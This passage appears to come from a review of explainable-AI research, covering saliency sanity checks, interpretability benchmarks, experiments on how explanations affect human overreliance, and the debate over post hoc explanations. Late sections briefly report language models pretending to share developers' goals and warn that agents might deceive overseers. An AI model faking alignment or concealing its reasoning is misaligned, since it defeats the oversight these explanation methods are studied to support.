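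However, this test evaluates the new model rather than the one being explained. Suppose a credit model relies entirely on salary and ignores how much tax a person pays. An explanation that ranks salary first is correct. But a new model trained without salary could do nearly as well by using tax, so the correct explanation would fail the test. Retraining a frontier model for every explanation method would also cost far too much.

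Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanks, so it meets the second condition when a tester blanks out a word, but the film-review classifier would not.

### Randomizing the weights

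A heat map that explains what a classifier has learned should change if the classifier loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew new maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but drops negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model, so a map can show a clear outline of a bird without revealing anything about the classifier.

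With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the input and so carries the picture into the map. But many scores changed sign, and their rank correlation with the original scores dropped to zero almost immediately. The scores therefore depended on the model, although a person looking at the map could easily have missed this dependence.

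In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten "0" looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

These results depend partly on the images. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The paper accepts that an explanation must depend on the model. Passing the test is weak evidence in any case, since a program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

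### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar findings about AI. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

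In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The only case where they worked little better than guessing was a control in which each word received a new random code every time it appeared.

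The random networks contained describable features, but these came from the text. They usually responded to one or a few word fragments, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to particular fragments in later layers. The standard score does not reflect this difference because it measures how easy a feature is to describe, not whether the network learned it.

Méloux and colleagues propose a simple check. Researchers apply their method to *B* random versions of the network and calculate

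*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

If 4 of 100 random versions do at least as well, *p* is 5/101, or about 0.05. A small *p* means random weights seldom produce such a good result. The check works with as few as 20 versions, and some ways of randomizing a network take no more computation than running it once.

One test compares probes on a trained model with probes on random versions of it. In BERT, an older language model, probes that separate positive from negative film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but their results were not distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which ones go with "awful". Probes for the location of named places in another model passed the test in its final layers, where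 they clearly outperformed probes on versions with random layers.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider beating random weights a very low bar. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered and how they measure error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

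*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the model's answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation has the lowest error, but several may tie. Take a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only *A* reproduces every output, as do a circuit with only *B* and one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because *A* and *B* tie.

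Further tests can distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. The same change to *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*, leaving the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which changes will distinguish the candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every explanation that fits, and to show how much the result varies with the data, the random starting point and the settings of the method.

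Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes proposed so far, such as random baselines for autoencoders, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is their answer to the possible objection that better methods would do more good than better statistics. Their framework can't stop anyone from choosing questions that suit a favorite explanation, though it makes the choice visible. It also excludes exploratory work, so an overseer looking for a problem nobody has thought of would have to find a candidate explanation before using the framework to test it.

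### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they know and test whether an explanation method recovers them. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small hand-built networks and formulas for their correct attribution scores. These scores are correct only relative to a chosen baseline, as with integrated gradients.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes Tracr, a program that converts short pieces of code into transformer weights, producing models whose circuits are known. Its test of AI agents as circuit explainers also uses models with known circuits, because a naturally trained model has no agreed explanation to grade against.

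*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features, some of which tend to occur together or belong to broader categories. One autoencoder design reconstructed these activations better than other designs by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

An artificial model is only as realistic as the assumptions behind it, and *SynthSAEBench* assumes superposition. If Cammarata is right that trained networks mostly don't use superposition, an autoencoder could do well on the benchmark and still explain a real model poorly.

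### Predicting the next answer

The remaining test needs no access to a model's internals. A person or another language model sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. The score is the change in the predictor's accuracy when the explanation is included, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 points. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the gain can also be negative, which means the explanation misled the predictor.

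Experiments on language models' explanations of their own answers have produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations improved predictions of the model's behavior for every model it tested, and that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. These findings are more encouraging than those of the hint experiments in the last section, which measured only whether a model mentions one particular influence.

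*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what an overseer investigates. Explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

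A false explanation can pass this test too. Suppose a lender's model penalizes Finnish speakers, but the explanation given is their neighborhood. If nearly all the Finnish speakers in the test live there, predictions of the model's decisions based on neighborhood will be right. To expose the error, the tester has to think of including a Finnish speaker who lives somewhere else.

### What the benchmarks rank highest

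In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models. Grad-CAM and a closely related method were best at placing the highlight inside a box drawn around the object, both on an older type of network and on most of the newer transformers. Both did poorly on transformers with a form of attention that needs less computation. Tests with exact object outlines instead of boxes showed that much of their advantage came from the box being too easy a target. One common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished between the methods.

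Rankings of methods are just as unstable for language models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared four methods for finding the parts of a prompt that an answer relied on. On one dataset with Llama 3 8B, AttriBot came first when the researchers removed the top-ranked part, but ContextCite came first when they removed the top five. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that rankings of methods for tracing answers to training data vary with the task, and that comparing activations can beat gradient-based methods that need far more computation.

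The main benchmark for mechanistic interpretability is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Its first part tests methods for finding circuits. The faithfulness of a circuit is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every part replaced by its value on a different input. If *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 for nothing and 4 for the circuit, then *f* is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measure *f* for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so a perfect method would score 0.

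A version of integrated gradients that scores the connections inside a network did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which teams improved on this method by combining several methods or by dropping connections with inconsistent effects. The table gives some scores from both, and lower scores are better. The first task is to complete sentences such as "John gave an apple to" with the right name.

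| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients on connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Changing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Dropping inconsistent connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Tests on GPT-2 alone would have made these methods look equally good. Changing each connection in turn also did worse than random on a model with a known circuit, although it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of changing several together.

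The second part of MIB tests whether a method can find a quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, then copy the part of the activation thought to hold the carry into a run on 17 + 25. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, this worked 54% of the time with a method that learns a direction specifically for the carry, 47% with a selection of the activation's original numbers, and 38% with sparse autoencoder features. Overall, Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than the original numbers.

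The largest model in MIB has eight billion weights, and the benchmark's tasks have short, known answers. Researchers also chose in advance which quantity to look for. If a frontier agent deleted a backup, its overseer would have no list of quantities to look for, and no benchmark results from a model as large as the agent's to help choose a method.

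## What explanations do to people's judgment

An explanation can pass every test in the last section and still not help the person who reads it. Developers who show explanations to doctors or loan officers are counting on those readers to use the explanations to notice when the system is wrong, and then make better decisions than they would have made with the answer alone.

Researchers test how explanations affect people's judgment by showing them to some participants and not to others. They need to separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, because average accuracy can hide a rise in overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its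 wrong ones, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of cases. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and are again right in 86% of cases, but overreliance has risen from 30% to 50%. If the AI later gets worse and is right only half the time, and people accept its answers at the same rates as before, those with explanations will be right in 72.5% of cases and those without them in 80%.

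### A biased model and 457 clinicians

A 2023 randomized trial by Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians' judgments change when the AI is badly wrong. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with estimates from a normal model, and three with estimates from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image the model had relied on.

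Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point fall in the last cell came from the biased model rather than the explanations, and the fall was larger without them. The estimated effect of the explanations is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row, a recovery of about 2.3 points. That difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the biased model's full effect.

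According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians either overlooked the highlighting or did not realize what it meant for the diagnosis.

A smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

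### Agreement without insight

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, volunteers working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI did so 87% of the time, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their understanding.

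Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually words highlighted by LIME. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and the largest bonuses went to workers who got more than 90% right, so nobody could earn one just by following the AI.

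On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, better than either the workers or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example above. For the reviews, short phrases highlighted by a researcher did not help significantly more than automatic highlights, so poor explanation quality is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of improvement.

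The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, workers who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's errors may have been obvious enough to make workers wary.

### Pooling the experiments

The result of a single experiment depends on its task, so meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, give a better idea of the usual effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each was expressed as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither showing an explanation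 nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into both.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered far more. In one set of experiments, the AI classified birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human review adds least when the system is better at the task than its reviewers.

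In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allow the second comparison.

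This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory because the analysis tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without. The gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was better at the task than they were, so explanations could produce the same pattern merely by persuading people to follow the AI. An experiment can show that explanations help people catch errors only if it reports what people did when the AI was wrong.

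### Reasons that contain no reason

People may respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked people waiting at a library photocopier to let her go first. About 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations affect trust in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, planned meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The two groups given explanations reported similar levels of trust, generally higher than the group without them. When the app recommended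 a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did.

Each group had only ten people, so this is weak evidence. The empty explanation for the salad also included the phrase "the best result", which is a claim about the meal, though an unsupported one.

Other evidence shows that people do react to the content of explanations, though not always in a useful way. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. Participants were judging the system by how plausible its explanations seemed. A faithful explanation can therefore reduce trust in an accurate model if the model relies on patterns that look strange to people,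 while a plausible explanation can lead people to trust a bad model too much.

Explanations can make people feel they understand an AI system better while leading them to rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that let people ask questions about an AI's advice. People felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly accounted for an increase in overreliance.

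### Explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes overreliance worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Supporting explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

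Explanations can do more harm when they support a false claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 online participants to rate whether headlines or trivia statements were true, then let them revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. A wrong verdict changed more people's minds when it came with an explanation, and these deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People who tended to think analytically were not necessarily harder to mislead. Explanations were less convincing when their logic did not support their conclusion.

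People in both experiments might have known some of the answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) chose to study people who could follow an argument but probably not solve the problem. The 125 paid volunteers had a high school education, and each saw eight problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was wrong on four. Volunteers earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The share of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

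| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing people arguments on both sides was the only format that clearly made them accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Palod and colleagues say it was the only one that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, since people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments overall (60.4%). Each figure in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of several percentage points could be due to chance. Even the best groups were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

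Experts might use AI explanations better than other people do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above radiologists without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

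Part of that advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for this difference. But the advantage was not significant when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. This restriction also removed cases where the advice could have mattered most.

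In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time. When given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. These rates do not support the study's conclusion that explanations helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Each diagnosis on the list came with a short justification, so the list gave reasons for several answers but may have given little reason to doubt the first.

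### When an explanation can be checked

In these experiments, the best results came from explanations that gave people something to check. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that he can leave with one month's notice. The explanation that most leases allow this gives him nothing to test. But if the AI cites clause 14 of his lease, he can check that clause in a minute instead of reading the whole lease. If the clause is about pets, he will know that something is wrong.

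The sources in Kim and colleagues' study make answers easier to check. Contradictions take even less effort to check, because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. Prior knowledge also makes checking easier. Palod and colleagues report that the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against were most helpful to people who doubted they could solve it.

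Cited sources protect people from wrong answers only if they open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users of an AI search tool rarely clicked on the links. Unopened links may only make an answer look well supported. Some work by the most capable models also can't be checked easily.

### Designs meant to reduce overreliance

Other designs try to make people think before they agree with the AI. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices that limited people's access to the AI's recommendation, so they had to form their own view. This significantly reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding, which could discourage them from using such a system.

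Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. The AI explained only its recommended answer when it was confident, and also highlighted the evidence for the alternative when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI seems not to have been enough, because someone who suspects it is wrong still has to find the right answer herself. This approach also gives no warning about errors the AI makes with full confidence.

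Simpler measures have similar limits. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), a disclaimer that stays on the screen can reduce overreliance. Marking the words a model is unsure of, or withholding its direct answer, also reduces it. But these two measures often slow people down, and they do not reliably help people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Less overreliance does not by itself mean better judgment, since a design that makes people suspicious of everything would also reduce it.

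Another approach is to have people and AI handle different parts of the work, rather than asking a person to approve or reject a finished answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work this way showed better results compared with both people alone and whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, because the comparison does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

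### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods have never been tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned a human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

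That figure is probably too low, because the search missed any paper that tested people without using one of the chosen phrases in its title or abstract. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences found that one in five had evaluated a method with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true count were ten times theirs, 93% of papers would still lack a test with people.

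The tests that do exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of doctors or pilots. Some only asked people whether they found the system explainable, a test that the empty explanations in the nutrition app might well have passed. Having people predict a model's next answer, one of the tests in the last section, is more objective, but Bansal and colleagues warn that it can be misleading about whether an explanation improves decisions.

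Robert Hoffman's review of 34 systems, introduced in the first section, suggests that many would do poorly in better tests. His categories include showing people where a system fails and diagnosing why, which the clinicians needed to know about the biased model. According to Afroogh and colleagues, he found that most of the systems instead offered shallow explanations that did little to help people understand the AI. They cite this to argue that experts should verify a system's outputs rather than try to explain a black box.

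## The field's open challenges and the dispute over its course

The people who build explanation methods already know about most of the weaknesses described so far. They disagree about whether better methods and definitions can fix these weaknesses, or whether explaining black-box models to their users was the wrong goal from the start.

### What researchers list as unsolved

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), lists 27 open problems in nine groups. Its 19 authors come from computer science, philosophy, law and other fields.

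| Group | One of its problems |
|---|---|
| New types of AI | Most methods explain models that pick a label or predict a number, not models that write text |
| Current methods | LIME and SHAP scores change with the settings a user chooses |
| Evaluation | Researchers have no agreed standard for a good explanation |
| Concepts | Researchers use "explainable" and "trustworthy" in conflicting ways |
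| Many dimensions | An account of how a model works doesn't show that its decision was lawful or fair |
| Human needs | A model may rely on patterns for which people have no concepts |
| Adjustment | Loan applicants, regulators and engineers need different explanations |
| Negative effects | A persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer |
| Society | Knowing the reason for a decision doesn't give a person the power to contest it |

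One way to explain an image model is to have a second model generate the image that most strongly activates some part of it. If the image is distorted, the viewer can't tell whether the first model learned something distorted or the second one generates images poorly. A wrong explanation can also shift blame. If it attributes a misdiagnosis to a nurse's typing error that the model in fact ignored, the nurse may be blamed for the developer's mistake. Longo and colleagues therefore want explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that people can say beforehand what evidence would prove them wrong. In the nurse's case, someone could test the explanation by correcting the typing error and running the model again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

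Their proposed solutions are often weaker than their accounts of the problems. They suggest combining attribution with other kinds of explanation, such as mechanistic interpretability, and taking the majority result across methods or using the results as votes on a list of hypotheses. But two methods can disagree because they address different questions, and a vote doesn't resolve that. They also suggest supplementing experiments on people with simulated participants. That would make studies cheaper, but researchers would have to assume that a simulated doctor overlooks the same heat map as a real one, when the experiment is meant to test whether real doctors overlook it.

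### What language models add

Surveys from 2025 extend the list to language models. Palikhe and colleagues argue that the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is worse in these models because they are larger and methods designed for simpler models miss much of how language models process context. Herrera, who also signed the manifesto, finds that the field still lacks shared standards and realistic benchmarks, and calls for tests that simulate actual use in medicine, law, education and finance. Such tests are hard to build without reference explanations known to be correct.

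Herrera describes an experiment by Taghanaki and Monteiro that needs no external reference. A model explains a concept, writes multiple-choice questions based on its explanation, and then answers them without seeing the explanation again. Models that explained fluently often got their own questions wrong. The test measures only consistency, so a model could pass it and still give a false account of how it reached a decision.

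Systems that combine text with images or video raise a further difficulty. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) showed the model Video-LLaMA2 four driving scenes and asked what was happening, then asked why, why not something else, and what would happen if the scene were different. The model answered correctly for three scenes. For the fourth, it gave a wrong explanation and could not justify it when asked to compare alternatives. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that a model should pass such follow-up questions before anyone trusts its explanations. This would catch some bad explanations, but four scenes are very few, and correct answers don't reveal which parts of the video the model used.

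The manifesto and the surveys agree that the field has no accepted way to evaluate explanations, that its older methods fit language models poorly, and that one explanation will not suit everyone. They offer much less help to an overseer who suspects an agent of hiding something. Herrera expects agents to become harder to understand as they act more independently, and wants explanation built into their design, but doesn't say how anyone would explain a decision that took thousands of steps. He also relays a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people cannot detect or rule out deception without seeing inside a model. Yet neither Herrera's list of research directions nor the three directions that Atakishiyev and colleagues propose include deliberate concealment.

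In 2023, Longo and colleagues warned that future superintelligent agents might learn to fool people by exploiting the concepts people use to understand them. They concluded that explanation could be only one of several safety tools, and that developers should not build such systems without strong reasons to believe they share human values. They thought near-term AI systems might not be capable enough to act against people on their own. Researchers have since caught language models well short of superintelligence pretending to share their developers' goals.

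### The argument from unfaithfulness

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 researchers, argued in *Beyond Explainable AI* that one part of the field cannot be repaired, namely the use of post hoc explanations of complex models to win or adjust end users' trust. End users include doctors and other experts who use a system, but not the developers who build it. The criticism does not apply to models that people can read, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

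The central argument has four steps:

1. A complete and faithful explanation would make the black box readable, as the first section noted.
2. An explanation of a model that remains a black box therefore differs from that model, or nobody knows whether it does.
3. Users can't tell where it differs. Simple stand-ins for a model also tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, which are the ones where people most want a reason.
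4. A user who trusts the system because of the explanation therefore has no good grounds for doing so.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that adding a second explanation to show how the first relates to the model leads to the same dilemma. A complete second explanation would make the model readable and the first explanation unnecessary, while an incomplete one would need a third, and so on without end.

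### Is an incomplete explanation a false one?

Afroogh and colleagues define incomplete explanations, which leave something out, separately from unfaithful ones, which misdescribe what the model does. But in the second step of their formal argument, they group all explanations with either fault into a single class.

In the invented credit model from the first section, for example, applicants with a debt of 20,000 euros and an income between 20,000 and 40,000 euros get a score of exactly 2.5 × income − 8, with income in units of 10,000. The bank lends if the score is above zero, so these applicants get the loan if they earn more than 32,000 euros. This rule is much simpler than the network and leaves out everyone with a different debt, but it is never wrong about the people it covers. It also needs no second explanation, because it includes the debt and income range to which it applies.

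Nobody can work out such a rule by hand for a large network, but a developer can build in a partial guarantee. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing Crohn's disease from radiology reports. One network selects some words from the report, and a second makes the diagnosis from those words alone. The diagnosis cannot have come from a sentence the second network never received. LIME only estimates the important words after a model has made its prediction. The guarantee is limited because the first network has read the whole report, and its choice of words may carry information that a human reader would miss. The system is also not post hoc, so it doesn't refute Afroogh and colleagues' argument about post hoc explanations, but it shows that an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be true.

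A partly false explanation may be useful. Longo and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether only true explanations give understanding. Some allow a few false parts, and others accept accounts that distort their subject throughout. A subway map shows distances inaccurately but still helps passengers reach the right station, though it would mislead anyone who used it to plan a walk. An explanation of a model could be useful in the same way if its users knew which questions it could reliably answer.

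### Measuring the errors

The third step is stronger, but testers can address it. Suppose a lender compares an explanation's predictions with the model's decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds 30 mismatches. The explanation is then wrong for roughly 2–4% of similar applicants. Measuring the error rate also ends the endless series of explanations, because a measurement doesn't need its own explanation.

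An average can hide the errors that worry Afroogh and colleagues. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants were close to the line between approval and refusal, and all 30 mismatches were among them, the explanation would be wrong for 60% of the borderline cases. The lender would have to test those cases separately and tell applicants the result. Users can ask a general-purpose model anything, so it is much less clear which cases a tester should sample.

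Developers are in a better position than users because they can treat an explanation as a guess and test it. An engineer who suspects that a classifier recognizes horses by a copyright tag can remove the tag and rerun it. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only an hour. Afroogh and colleagues accept this use and observe that the methods have mostly helped developers, although DARPA's program was meant for end users.

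Even developers can't always tell why an explanation looks wrong. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of a language model that chose scanning protocols for brain patients. An attribution method highlighted certain words in the request, and deleting those words made the model perform much worse, so the explanation passed a standard test. But specialists who looked at the highlighted words found that many were generic and that clinically decisive ones were often missing. The study's results couldn't show whether the model was using the wrong words, the method was misreporting which words it used, or the deletion test was too crude to detect the problem.

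The objection that explanations are unfaithful to the model is weaker than its proponents claim, because an explanation can be partial and still true. The objection still holds when users receive an explanation with no stated limits or error rate and no way to check it. Most explanations that companies show to the public are of this kind, and the experiments on human judgment give little reason to think that users compensate for what is missing.

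### Repair or replace

Other critics want the field to define its problems properly before anyone abandons it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Stefan Haufe and his colleagues asked researchers to state exactly which question a method should answer, so that others could test whether its answers are correct. With a precise definition, the doctor in the paper's example of age and blood pressure still wouldn't know whether age causes the disease, but she would know that the score doesn't show this.

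Haufe also signed *Beyond Explainable AI*, so the two camps overlap. The paper compares reformers' efforts to improve a method built on a contradiction to repairing the walls of a house with bad foundations. It also rejects the compromise of having experts check explanations before users see them, since an expert's approval wouldn't make an unfaithful explanation true. That is a good reply to anyone who wants experts to judge whether explanations sound right, but a poor one to Haufe, who wants to test whether explanations are accurate.

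### The four proposed directions

Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations for end users with four lines of work:

- **Interactive AI**, the main proposal, has experts in each field help to build systems and then verify their outputs. Review panels would set criteria, run standard tests and issue certificates, and auditors would keep checking accuracy in different settings.
- **AI epistemology** would work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge, and what peer review and replication should look like for such results.
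- **User-sensible AI** would drop the search for one explanation that suits everybody. A doctor would interpret a medical system's verified results for patients, and a child development specialist would do so for families.
- **Model-centered interpretability** would keep LIME, SHAP, circuits and similar tools for developers, who would use them to study and correct models without claiming to explain the world.

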